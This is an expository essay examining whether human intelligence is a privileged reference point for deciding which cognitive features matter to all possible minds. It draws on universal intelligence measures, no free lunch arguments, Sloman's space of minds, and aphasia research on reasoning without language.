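# Whether human intelligence is a privileged reference point for judging which cognitive features matter to all possible minds

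## The question and the main answers

People can keep only a few items in mind at once, use language, and build on inventions that earlier generations left them. A description of human intelligence has to include these features, but it is much less clear that a description of intelligence in general would. Any intelligent being may need something like language, while the narrow span of attention may be an accident of primate brains that a differently built mind would do better without. Asking whether human intelligence is a privileged reference point means asking how anyone could distinguish what every intelligence needs from what is peculiar to one species.

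General intelligence is the ability to reach a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, and it is a matter of degree. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a paper on how to test machines, illustrates this with the human body. Human bodies evolved for running on the East African savanna, yet people climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball. That range is wide, but it becomes very narrow if the places where a body might have to work include the surface of Venus and the atmosphere of Jupiter. The paper argues that human minds are general in the same limited way.

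A cognitive feature is any capacity, mechanism or structure of a mind. Examples include language, the layered cortex of the human brain, and a world model, which is an internal representation from which an agent can predict the results of its actions. Importance here means how much a feature contributes to what a mind can do, regardless of the feature's moral significance. This is hard to judge for minds in general, partly because humans have mostly had only themselves to generalise from. *Intelligence Primer* (2025) describes this as a problem "where the only example is ourselves".

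### What human limits might explain

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) proposes a way to sort the features. He starts with the problems a creature has to solve and the limits it faces, then asks what a good solution looks like, and considers brains only after that. He argues that human problems all come with the same limits: people have little time to learn, one brain's worth of computation, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another.

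The first limit is time, because a person has well under a million hours of experience to learn from. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Griffiths converts into more than 5,000 years of non-stop talking. Engineers can often collect more data when a system learns too slowly, but a child can't, and so has to start with leanings towards the right conclusions, which researchers call inductive biases.

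Griffiths argues that people break problems into parts because their computation is limited. His example is the Rubik's cube. Any position can be solved in at most 20 moves, but those shortest solutions have little structure, and he describes them as sitting in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. Their methods go through intermediate goals, such as finishing one side, and fit into a short booklet. Griffiths therefore disagrees with early AI researchers, who treated subgoals as part of what thinking is. He argues that a system with enough computation could plan all the way to the end without forming any.

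Language, teaching and inherited inventions come from the limit on communication. If one person could hand over a lifetime's experience as a file, there would be much less need to describe it in words. Machines can do roughly this, since an engineer can copy what one system has learned straight into another, and Griffiths therefore expects that some AI systems will lack these human features without being any less intelligent. (The few items that people can hold in mind are a different sort of case. They look more like one of the limits than like a way of coping with one.)

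This argument leaves a good deal open. Most vertebrates do not talk, though Griffiths notes that all of them share these limits. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) grants that other animals have cultural traditions, but treats humans as uniquely adapted for passing on information accurately enough for it to accumulate over generations. So the limits may explain why language is useful, but something else has to explain why one lineage developed it. The idea of "enough computation" also has a problem, because no physical machine has an unlimited supply. A computer that can plan a full solution to a Rubik's cube will meet some larger problem that it can't plan through, and subgoals may become useful again there. Relying on subgoals could therefore be common to all finite minds whose problems are hard enough for them, rather than peculiar to humans.

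### The space of possible minds

The question concerns a much larger class of minds than the humans and machines Griffiths compares. Aaron Sloman, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University of Birmingham, gave that class its usual name in a 1984 paper, "The structure of the space of possible minds", which the science writer Philip Ball (2022) quotes at length. Sloman began by observing that there is "not just one sort of mind", since adults differ from infants, cultures from one another, chimpanzees from mice, and all of these from machines. Even two identical computers can behave very differently if they run different programs.

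Sloman wanted researchers to give up the idea of a single major boundary between things with minds and things without. He also rejected the usual alternative, a smooth scale from the simplest mind to the cleverest. He thought the space of possible minds has many discontinuities and many extremes. He proposed classifying systems by what they can and cannot do, including internal activities such as recognising a face, and then explaining what gives each system its abilities.

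Later writers have mostly widened the range of minds under consideration. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes extraterrestrial minds, artificial ones, and minds that evolution could have produced but never did. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, equates minds with software and argues from this that there are infinitely many. General claims can still hold across an infinite class. There are infinitely many flat triangles, for example, and the angles of every one add up to 180 degrees. But inspecting minds one at a time won't settle what all minds need, just as nobody established the fact about triangles by measuring them one at a time.

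In *The Book of Minds*, Ball develops Sloman's phrase into something closer to a map. He places minds in a space of many dimensions, perhaps including memory, purpose and conscious experience. Humans form a cloud of points, with a chimpanzee cloud perhaps nearby and bird and octopus minds further off. Humanity is one location, and Ball sees "no particular reason to regard it as special". He concedes that nobody yet knows what the coordinates are, but this matters more than he allows. Without axes, there is no fact about which minds are near each other, and we can't tell whether the human cloud's location is arbitrary or in a region that every very general mind would have to pass through.

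### Three answers

"Universal", "relative" and "pluralist" are convenient labels for this discussion. None of the writers cited under them has endorsed the view as stated, and several argued for something narrower.

On the universal view, some features central to humans matter to every general intelligence, regardless of which minds we know about. The best reason to believe it is that problems constrain solutions. Any agent in the physical world has finite data, finite computing power and an uncertain future. If those conditions leave only a few good ways to think, capable minds will share them no matter what they are made of. The psychologist Roger Shepard, as Griffiths describes him, studied ideal solutions to abstract problems in the hope of finding universal laws of cognition. Griffiths's own argument gives the view some conditional support, since he expects an autonomous space probe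 with little power and a slow link to Earth to develop characteristics similar to human ones. Its defenders still have to show that there are only a few good solutions, and that the shared features are specific enough to be interesting, since "every agent must somehow use information" would be true but would tell us almost nothing about humans.

The relative view, which is more cautious, holds that one can call a feature important only relative to the most capable intelligence known so far, and that the verdict may change when a more capable one appears. Its strongest support is the record of past verdicts. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, which sets out a measure meant to apply to any machine, notes that people once considered memory and arithmetic tasks hallmarks of human intelligence. These tasks are trivial for machines. Klowden and Tao (2026) point out in *Mathematical methods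 and human thought in the age of AI* that chess also served as a test of intelligence until engines won by mechanically exploring possible moves. The AI pioneer Allen Newell had written in 1973 that chess involves planning, means-ends analysis and several kinds of learning. This is true of human players, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by search, without the general abilities on Newell's list.

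A relative claim would have survived that defeat, because the best chess players known before the engines did rely on those abilities. But such a claim does not cover minds nobody has met, which are the minds the question was about. The chess example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Deep Blue could do little except play chess. It showed that one task does not require certain human abilities, but not whether a *general* intelligence could manage without them. *On the Measure of Intelligence* comes close to the relative view when it ties valid measurement of intelligence to human tasks and values. But it uses humans as the reference because people care about human tasks and can recognise them, so a more capable machine would not automatically become the new reference.

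On the pluralist view, how much a cognitive feature matters depends on the task, the environment and the mind's design, so no single ranking of features covers all minds. Sloman (1996) gives the strongest reason for this view in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*. He distinguishes design space, the range of ways to build a behaving system, from niche space, the range of requirements such a system might have to meet. Generally, several designs can meet the same requirements, and comparing them reveals trade-offs along several dimensions rather than one best design. On this account, the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, covers only a tiny part of niche space, since a machine could pass it and still be unable to learn to fly an airliner.

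Sloman's simplest example is the purely reactive system, which responds as soon as a trigger occurs and cannot represent several possible actions and compare them before it acts. Insects may work this way. If such a system suits its niche, Sloman says, its inflexibility does not matter, and adding the ability to deliberate would presumably use more energy and delay its responses for little gain.

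The biological diversity behind this argument is real, but much of it comes from creatures with narrow niches, and general intelligence is by definition the ability to cope with a wide range of niches. Designs that diverge when each has a single job might converge when each has to do nearly everything. They also might not, and Sloman stresses how much even humans differ from one another. Pluralists and universalists disagree largely about whether this convergence would happen, which evidence from specialized animals such as insects can't settle.

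### Starting point or standard

Human intelligence can play two roles in the study of other minds, and the two are easy to confuse. It can be a starting point, where researchers begin with the mind they know best, use the terms developed to describe it, and revise them as they learn more. Or it can be a standard that other minds must meet to count as intelligent at all.

The first role is hard to object to. Even Sloman, who opposes using humans as the yardstick, calls everyday psychology "as good a starting place as any" for thinking about architectures. In the later *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (2002), he compares ordinary mental concepts with early concepts of matter. Chemists still talk about iron and water, but the theory of atomic structure added isotopes and new compounds and made the old words more precise. He expects theories of mental architecture to extend and refine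 words like "emotion" and "awareness" in much the same way. The comparison is limited, he adds, because the physical world has one underlying architecture while minds have many, and each may need its own family of concepts. In his example, awareness in a flea is very different from awareness in the chimpanzee it has bitten. Starting with human concepts and refining them carefully therefore doesn't guarantee a vocabulary that fits every mind.

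Ball objects to the second role. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, a talk named after Sloman's idea, he argues that people must stop measuring all other minds against the human one to understand those minds or their own. Otherwise, he warns, they will read human qualities into AI and come to regard human thought as mere machinery. In *The Book of Minds* he adds that a machine that reproduced human behaviour might still have a quite different kind of mind. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) finds this habit of measuring against humans, known as anthropocentric bias, most pronounced in psychometrics, the discipline of mental testing. But rejecting the human standard does not require adopting present-day computers as the standard, which Edge's *Don’t Be A Chauvinist About Thinking* treats as the opposite error. If computers were the standard, emotion and reliance on other people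 would look like defects in thinking, even though there is evidence that emotion sometimes improves it.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on the inner workings of language models, extends the case against using human intelligence as the standard. A machine might exceed human abilities in ways people still recognise, or pursue goals people can still describe. It might also organise its thinking around distinctions that humans do not have, in which case human cognition would be only a partial measure of what a mind can represent. This possibility is hard to dismiss but also hard to confirm, because the people checking for such distinctions would not have them.

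Klowden and Tao argue that people long placed human intelligence at the centre of the cognitive universe, as they once placed the Earth at the centre of the physical one, and are now discovering or building other "planets" of intelligence. They would rather accept that human and artificial intelligences belong to the same category than argue over which deserves the centre. The analogy is good, but it supports only some generalisations from humans to other minds. Because the Earth is an ordinary planet, physicists could apply laws worked out here to Mars, but they could not assume that Mars had oceans or a single large moon. Learning that the Earth was not at the centre did not tell them which facts about it held elsewhere, and a Copernican view of minds does not tell us which features of human intelligence are general. Four kinds of evidence bear on that question: inference from the single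 human example, comparison with animals that evolved intelligence separately, proofs about what any capable agent must have, and experiments on artificial systems.

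## What it means for a feature to be important to all minds

None of this evidence can settle much until the claim is clear, because "this feature is important to all minds" can mean at least four things. It can mean that every general intelligence has the feature, that none could work without it, that it usually improves performance, or that it explains much of what a mind does. A feature can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

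One example is the travelling salesman problem, in which the task is to find the shortest route through a set of points. François Chollet reports in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that people solve small versions on a flat map quickly and almost perfectly, because they can use perceptual skills that evolved for navigation. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest point next. Human spatial perception helps to explain both results, since it is useful for finding the shortest route but not much use for finding the longest. Neither task requires it, because a computer can search through routes without seeing anything.

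A feature can also be necessary but explain very little. A general intelligence presumably needs some way to take in information about its surroundings, but this doesn't explain why one chess player beats another. A feature can even be unavoidable and useless. Every brain and computer we know of gives off heat when it works, and perhaps every physical mind must, but the heat doesn't help it think.

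Whether "shared by all minds" differs from "necessary" depends on which minds we include. Suppose every general intelligence that ever exists is either a human or a machine trained on human writing. All of them will know something of human language, but this won't show whether a mind could do without it. If we also include minds that could exist but never will, a feature they all share is one that no mind could lack, so being shared and being necessary are the same. Surveys of actual minds, however large, can establish only that those minds share a feature.

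The difference between useful and necessary abilities comes up in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which tries to define intelligence for machines of any kind. Legg and Hutter discuss a statement signed by 52 experts that lists reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning among the abilities that make up intelligence. They agree that people who lacked any one of these would cope with fewer environments, which makes the abilities useful. But they define intelligence as the effect of such abilities, whatever they are, and note that other abilities, including some that humans lack, might have the same effect.

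All four claims concern functional importance, not moral importance. The capacity to feel pain may affect how we ought to treat a mind even if a mind without it would perform just as well. Legg and Hutter count consciousness and emotion only so far as they change performance, and they add that they aren't denying that either exists. Their approach also doesn't imply a view about the value of either.

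### Why an average needs a weighting

Of the four claims, usefulness is the easiest to make exact. The average importance of a feature is the expected performance of minds that have it, minus the expected performance of matched minds that lack it. "Matched" means alike in every other respect. Since minds perform differently in different environments, the average also needs a weighting, which is a rule saying how much each environment counts:

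average importance = Σ w(e) × [performance in e with the feature − performance in e without it]

Here e stands for an environment, w(e) is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Legg and Hutter describe some very simple agents, introduced for another purpose, that can serve as matched pairs. Their basic agent keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and how much reward followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. One of their environments gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its action in the previous round. The basic agent can't learn this because its table has no place for its own previous action. An agent of the same design can learn it if its table covers the last two rounds.

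Another environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward. Climbing earns nothing, but in the next round the agent slides down and gets sixteen times what resting would have earned in that round. The rewards halve each round, so if resting now earns 1, resting twice earns 1.5, while climbing and then sliding earns 8. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from occasional random moves, while one that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards will climb.

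Looking ahead helps only in combination with memory, though. The agent on the slide gets no information about where it is, so it can tell that it has reached the top only by remembering that it climbed. If we give the basic agent, which doesn't remember this, the ability to look ahead, its estimate for the second round will be the same whatever it does in the first, so its choices won't change. The value of a feature therefore depends on which mind has it, and a full average needs weights for the minds that might have the feature as well as for the environments they might meet.

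Legg and Hutter argue that the agent with the longer memory can adapt to any regularity the basic agent can, and will therefore do better "in general". There must be exceptions, because a longer memory means a larger table, which takes longer to fill. Where the earlier round makes no difference, the agent with the longer memory has to learn several times what the basic agent learns once.

Suppose a feature raises performance by 0.4 in environments of type A and lowers it by 0.2 in environments of type B. The feature might be deliberation, which Sloman thought would mostly use up an insect's time and energy. If type A has a weight of 0.5, the average effect is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2, or +0.1. If type A has a weight of 0.2, the average is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.2, or −0.08. In general, with a weight of p on type A, the average is 0.6p − 0.2, which is positive only when p is more than one third.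 Two researchers could therefore agree about the result of every experiment and still disagree about whether the feature is useful on average, because one gives type A more than a third of the weight and the other gives it less.

A feature that never hurts and sometimes helps has a positive average effect under every weighting that counts the environments where it helps. If a feature hurts in even one environment, its average effect becomes negative when nearly all the weight is placed there.

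Unless we restrict the environments we consider, neither learning nor planning can help a mind in some environments without harming it in others. This follows from a theorem that Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They considered all the environments that a computer program could in principle simulate, and showed that if one agent does better than another in some of them, it does worse in others. The proof takes two agents and finds the first situation in which they would act differently. Some program describes an environment that leads both agents to that situation, then gives one of them the maximum reward forever and the other nothing ever again. Another program does the reverse. The two agents can be the same mind with and without some feature, so any feature that changes the mind's behaviour does harm in some environment.

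A story in *Universal Intelligence* describes an environment of this sort. A questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?" A person gets each note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. By the thirteenth note, a person who learns from experience will be answering yes, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might answer no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means doing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows, rather than succeeding every time. That seems right, but what is likely depends on how much weight each possible questioner gets, so a weighting is still needed.

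So any claim that a feature never hurts has to exclude some environments. Excluding only the very complicated ones won't be enough, because the environment in Leike and Hutter's proof needs only a finite number of internal states.

### Counting every problem equally

According to the no free lunch theorem, as Chollet states it, any two optimisation algorithms (procedures that search for good solutions) perform equally well on average if we give every possible problem the same weight. This weighting may look like the fairest choice because it favours no kind of mind.

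Suppose someone writes down four digits, each 0 or 1, and shows the first three to a player, who guesses the fourth. Of the sixteen possible lists, only two begin with the three digits the player sees, and one ends in 0 and the other in 1. If all sixteen lists count equally, every method of guessing is right half the time. A player who has seen 0, 0, 0 does no better by guessing 0 than by guessing 1. With this weighting, the ability to learn from the digits already shown has an average importance of zero.

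This result depends on weighting all problems equally. Most of the lists in the game have no pattern that continues, and in most of the problems the theorem averages over, what one has found out so far is likewise no guide to the rest. Chollet points out that the tasks that matter in our universe are not distributed like this, because its laws of physics make it a specialised environment. Other writers have used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that it has no bearing on their own measure, which does not use equal weights. The measure could not use them, because it covers infinitely many environments and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1.

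Holm and Banerjee (2024), in *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines*, draw the stronger conclusion from the theorem that there may be no universal intelligence, and that we have to decide which tasks we care about before we can compare minds. Dogs, for example, are much better than people at processing smells and sounds, but people rank themselves above dogs because they have defined intelligence by the tasks that matter to people. The point about dogs is good, but it doesn't depend on the theorem. The theorem shows that all minds are equal when tasks are weighted uniformly. It doesn't rule out another weighting with a better justification than that we care about the tasks it favours. Holm and Banerjee also want a less human-centred idea of intelligence, but it is hard to see how choosing the tasks we care about could lead to one.

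### Giving simple environments more weight

Legg and Hutter propose to weight environments by how simple they are. Their measure of an agent's intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
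- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. It stands for the agent's ability to achieve goals there.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This is called Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has a high one.
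- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Every extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.
- Υ is the total of all these weighted performances. Legg and Hutter call it the agent's universal intelligence.

With this weighting, the average importance of a feature is the Υ of a mind that has it minus the Υ of a matched mind that doesn't. (If the weights total less than 1, this changes the scale but not the sign.) One sensible result is that Deep Blue scores below even the basic agent with its table, because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complicated one. Legg and Hutter are much less sure about humans. People should manage the simplest environments, but much of the brain is specialised for signals from human sense organs, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score as well. If so, humans would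 not be an obvious reference point on this measure.

The argument for the weighting comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers but gives 58 next, yet intelligence tests count 10 as the correct answer. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents, on average, for preferring simple hypotheses, and giving simple environments more weight has that effect.

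*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The argument does have a gap, because Occam's razor is a rule about what to believe when several hypotheses fit the evidence, but the measure uses it to decide which environments count. A mind that prefers simple explanations then scores well partly because the measure favours simple worlds, so its high score can't be independent evidence that every mind needs a preference for simplicity.

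The weighting also means that built-in knowledge of a particular environment, such as knowledge of Earth's roads, adds very little to an agent's Υ, even if it is useful there. The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives the simpler ones more probability, and chooses the action with the best expected result. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car that AIXI was driving. Google's self-driving system starts with a lot of knowledge about our environment and would drive better, although it would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

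Nobody could build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The 2007 paper had already suggested generating environments from random programs, testing an agent on a large sample of them, and replacing K with a measure of complexity that also accounts for a program's running time. Such a test would estimate Υ but would not provide a reason to choose this weighting over others.

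### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore define K relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. An environment may have a short description on one reference machine and a long one on another, so how simple it is depends partly on the choice of machine.

Holm and Banerjee give an example with the same structure, though they use it to make a different point. They imagine showing pictures of cows and crocodiles to a person who has never seen either. The person might sort the pictures by animal, because they already have the concept of an animal. For an image classifier that starts without that concept, sorting by background colour might be simpler. Both follow Occam's razor but reach different rules, because which rule is simplest depends on what the learner already has.

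For some purposes, the choice of machine hardly matters. Any of these machines can imitate any other with a translator program, so moving to a new machine raises the complexity of an environment by no more than the length of the translator. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that this is enough for prediction. When the standard method predicts a sequence that a program generates, a change of machine alters the number of errors by at most a constant, which matters less as the sequence gets longer. There is no such guarantee for AIXI. An agent that acts can make a mistake it never gets a chance to correct, and it may never try the action that would have shown it was wrong. The scores are also sensitive to the choice of machine. K is in the exponent, so a translator of only 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

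Leike and Hutter show how much the choice of reference machine can distort scores. In one of their environments, the first action leads either to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment 0.999 of the total weight. An agent then scores more than 0.999 if its first action is right and less than 0.001 if it is wrong, regardless of what else it can do. By the same method, for any version of AIXI, some reference machine gives it a score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. And for any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score very close to the maximum.

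Some versions of AIXI are stupid by ordinary standards. One such agent starts out nearly certain that any departure from a fixed policy will send it to hell. It follows the policy as long as it expects at least some minimum reward from doing so, and therefore never learns that its belief is false.

Likewise, if a cognitive feature changes what an agent does, its average importance is positive on some reference machine and negative on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective", which is true if all reference machines are equally good. But their own machines are contrived, and they say such machines should count as unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already recognized in 2007 that changing the machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple, and they said the order of their simple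 agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a "natural" universal machine. As Leike and Hutter report, Müller (2010) tried to rate universal machines by how easily they can imitate one another, and found that the procedure has no stable solution. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some agreed machine, but then someone has to choose the agreed machine. This requirement also might not exclude much. For example, one machine makes an agent keep to a fixed policy whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, yet ordinary programs need only about ten extra bits to run on that machine.

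### Keeping to human tasks

If mathematics does not supply a weighting, people can choose one openly. Chollet builds this choice into his definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a stated scope of tasks, allowing for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks go beyond that experience. Intelligence in this sense can be measured only after the scope is stated.

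People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists describe this pattern with a single general factor, called g. This factor summarises differences among humans, so it can't show that human abilities cover everything a mind might do. In Chollet's comparison between minds and bodies, scores in different sports would also be correlated, but the resulting factor of physical fitness would not make human bodies any less specialised. Test designers include only tasks that humans can do, so they leave out abilities that most people lack, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads, planning well for more than a few years ahead, or finding their way around in four dimensions.

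Chollet argues that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective" and that human-relevant tasks are, for now, the only scope researchers can meaningfully assess. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all intelligence on one absolute scale and holds that a human-centred frame of reference is both legitimate and necessary.

This is sensible advice for anyone designing a test for machines that will work among people, but it helps less with the question about all minds. If only human tasks are considered, language will count as important partly because so many of those tasks consist of dealing with people who talk. The claim that only human tasks can be assessed is also a claim about what is practical, and it may be too strong even now, since trainers can measure how well a dog follows a scent.

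The claim about subjectivity is harder to dismiss, but it applies only to how much weight each environment gets. People may have no objective reason to care about one environment more than another, but it can still be an objective fact that a feature helps a given mind in a given environment. In the earlier example, the figures of 0.4 and −0.2 describe what the feature does in environments of type A and type B, and they stay the same whatever anyone cares about, while their average depends on the weights chosen.

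### Tests for any kind of subject

José Hernández-Orallo has worked on tests that measure the same ability in any subject, a kind of test that Chollet thinks is unsound. This project, called universal psychometrics, covers humans, other animals, machines, and groups or mixtures of these. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, he and David Dowe describe a universal test as a single task with many possible interfaces. The task has to be exactly the same for every subject, but the examiner adapts how each one receives it and responds.

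They show why the interface matters with the case of Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. People assumed she was in a vegetative state until somebody realised she could spell out words by blinking. Their suggested general rule is that a fair interface must not add information about the task or hide any. This deals with one real source of bias, since a mind can fail a test just because it cannot see the screen or press the button.

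The tasks in Hernández-Orallo's C-test, from around 2000, come from the same mathematics as Legg and Hutter's measure. They are letter series like those in ordinary intelligence tests, but their difficulty is calculated rather than based on how well people do on them. The series a, d, g, j (the next letter is m) has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the next letter is g) has a complexity of 12. The calculation takes running time into account, so a computer can carry it out.

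A later design by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replaces the average over all environments with a test that starts with very simple environments and makes them more complex and faster as the subject succeeds. The score depends on how far the subject gets, and the examiner can stop at any time and still have an estimate. This is a clear improvement on Υ as a practical test, but it still contains a weighting. The designers choose a measure of complexity and a class of environments that separates better subjects from worse ones, and those choices determine which abilities will take a subject furthest.

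Researchers tested a simplified prototype on humans and some standard learning programs, using the same exercises through different interfaces. The humans did not clearly win. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo list several possible reasons: the patterns were not very complex, there was no noise, the exercises involved no social behaviour, and the prototype did not adapt to the subject. These are real shortcomings, and they may well be right to conclude that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. But the result looked wrong in the first place because people expected humans to win, so they were still using the human case to check a test that was designed to work without it.

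### Agreement among reasonable weightings

There may still be a way to call a feature objectively useful. We could say that it is useful if its average importance is positive under every reasonable weighting. In the earlier example, the average was 0.6p − 0.2, where p is the weight of type A. If every reasonable weighting gives type A at least 0.4, the average is never below +0.04, and people who disagree about the exact weights can all agree that the feature is useful. If some reasonable weightings give type A only 0.2, the question has no objective answer. (The same could happen with whole minds, which is one reason to doubt that a single scale can rank them all.)

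Much then depends on what "reasonable" means. If it means "in line with what people find important", the restrictions still rely on the human standard, so they need a different basis.

Physics is one possible source of a weighting over environments. A reasonable weighting could leave out environments that break the laws of nature, since those laws hold for every physical mind. But those laws don't determine how to count the environments that remain. If we count by volume, nearly all of the universe is close to empty space, where hardly any feature of any mind would be useful. If we count only the places where minds arise, the average instead favours whatever helped those minds to arise.

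Leike and Hutter mention "symmetric" weightings, which give a score of one half to an agent that acts at random. Suppose that total reward is on a scale from 0 to 1, and that every environment has an equally weighted twin that is identical except that a reward of r becomes 1 − r. An agent that ignores its rewards will behave the same way in both, so its results will add up to 1 and its average will be exactly one half. To do better, an agent has to respond to its rewards. This holds under every symmetric weighting, however the weights are spread among the pairs, and the argument makes no reference to humans. The result is modest and covers only one very basic feature, but it shows that a claim about importance can hold despite wide disagreement over weights.

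Symmetric weightings may not be reasonable for all minds. On Earth, food is reliably good for animals and being eaten is reliably bad, so a creature in a stable niche can inherit the right reactions, as Sloman's insects may do, and has much less need to learn from reward. A symmetric weighting gives equal importance to worlds in which the good and bad outcomes are reversed, even though the creature doesn't have to deal with those worlds. The assumption is more plausible for a general intelligence, because a mind that has to cope with a wide range of environments can't rely on the same things being good in all of them.

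So "objective" can still mean "true under every reasonable weighting", but only for claims that specify which minds and environments they cover. Theorems that capable agents must have certain features are similar, since each starts by specifying a class of agents and the tasks they can do. Applying such a claim to all possible minds requires showing that all of them, or at least all the generally intelligent ones, meet its conditions.

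## Which features human intelligence depends on

A feature can accompany human intelligence without contributing to it. Most people, for example, process language mainly in the left half of the brain, but nobody would expect every intelligent being to do the same. Anyone who argues that a feature matters to all minds because it matters to human intelligence must therefore first show that human intelligence depends on it.

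The most direct test is ablation, which means removing or disabling one part of a system to see what it can no longer do. Researchers may not do this to people, but strokes and infections can disable parts of the brain. We have a lot of this evidence about language, which is often proposed as what makes human thought special.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review this evidence in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. They reason that if some kind of thinking requires language, people who lose their language should also lose that kind of thinking, and healthy people should use their brain's language areas when they think that way.

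### People who lost their language

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men in their fifties with severe aphasia from extensive damage to the left side of the brain. None could reliably tell whether "The man killed the lion" went with a picture of a man killing a lion or one of a lion killing a man. On 100 written sentences of this sort, they got 42, 43 and 49 right, and guessing would have given about 50.

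Subtraction poses a similar problem, because 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers in different roles. The men got 40, 35 and 37 of 40 such subtractions right. They also each solved between 43 and 52 of 64 problems with brackets, such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2). Someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6, but only a handful of the men's mistakes were of this kind. So they could use structure in arithmetic that they could no longer use in sentences.

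People with aphasia can also keep their understanding of what others believe. In a typical test of false belief, the patient sees that a familiar container holds something unexpected and has to work out what a newcomer will think is inside. *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2006) describes a patient, PH, who had severe trouble with grammar, including sentences of the form "she thinks that the box is empty". PH made almost no mistakes on false belief tests, and did equally well on a wordless test that required tracking one person's belief about another's belief.

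In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) gave two people with severe aphasia pairs of number lists and asked them to find the rule that turned the first list into the second. For example, the rule that turns [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7] is to copy the last number to the front. According to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*, the two patients solved 76 and 98 percent of the problems, about as well as healthy people. They also got 25 and 26 out of 30 on a test of completing patterns of shapes.

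These studies involve very few people. One of the two patients in the logic study was probably also in the arithmetic study twenty years earlier, since the initials (S.A.) and the unusual kind of injury match and the ages fit. But a single person who can reason without language would be enough to refute the claim that nobody can.

Another worry is that an injured brain may reorganise itself, a possibility that *Differentiating core and co-opted mechanisms in calculation* raises for patients who can still do arithmetic. Reorganisation would matter a great deal to a study of how healthy people calculate, but it matters much less to whether calculation *requires* language, since a brain that has found another way to calculate is still calculating without language.

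### What healthy brains do

Fedorenko and colleagues describe a language network, a set of connected brain areas that respond to speech, writing and signing. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood, shows that these areas are largely quiet when healthy people do arithmetic, follow computer code or think about what somebody else believes, and that other networks handle these tasks.

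Kean and colleagues scanned 17 to 23 healthy adults for each of their imaging tasks. In one task, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. Suppose the first statement is that a block can't be yellow if it is large. If the second is that the block is large, it is easy to conclude that it isn't yellow. It is harder to conclude that the block isn't large after reading that it is yellow, although the two arguments use almost the same words. The language network showed little or no extra response to the harder arguments.

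This comparison can't show that people reason through the easier arguments without language, because it subtracts any brain activity common to both versions, and people had to read both. The tasks with number lists and shapes mostly avoid this problem, and the language network responded little or not at all to the reasoning in them either.

Activity in a brain area during a task also doesn't prove that the task needs that area. Fedorenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which healthy people's language areas responded to pictures of events, though less than to descriptions of the same events in words. Patients with damage to those areas understood the pictures as well as healthy people did, which ruled out the possibility that understanding them depends on the language areas.

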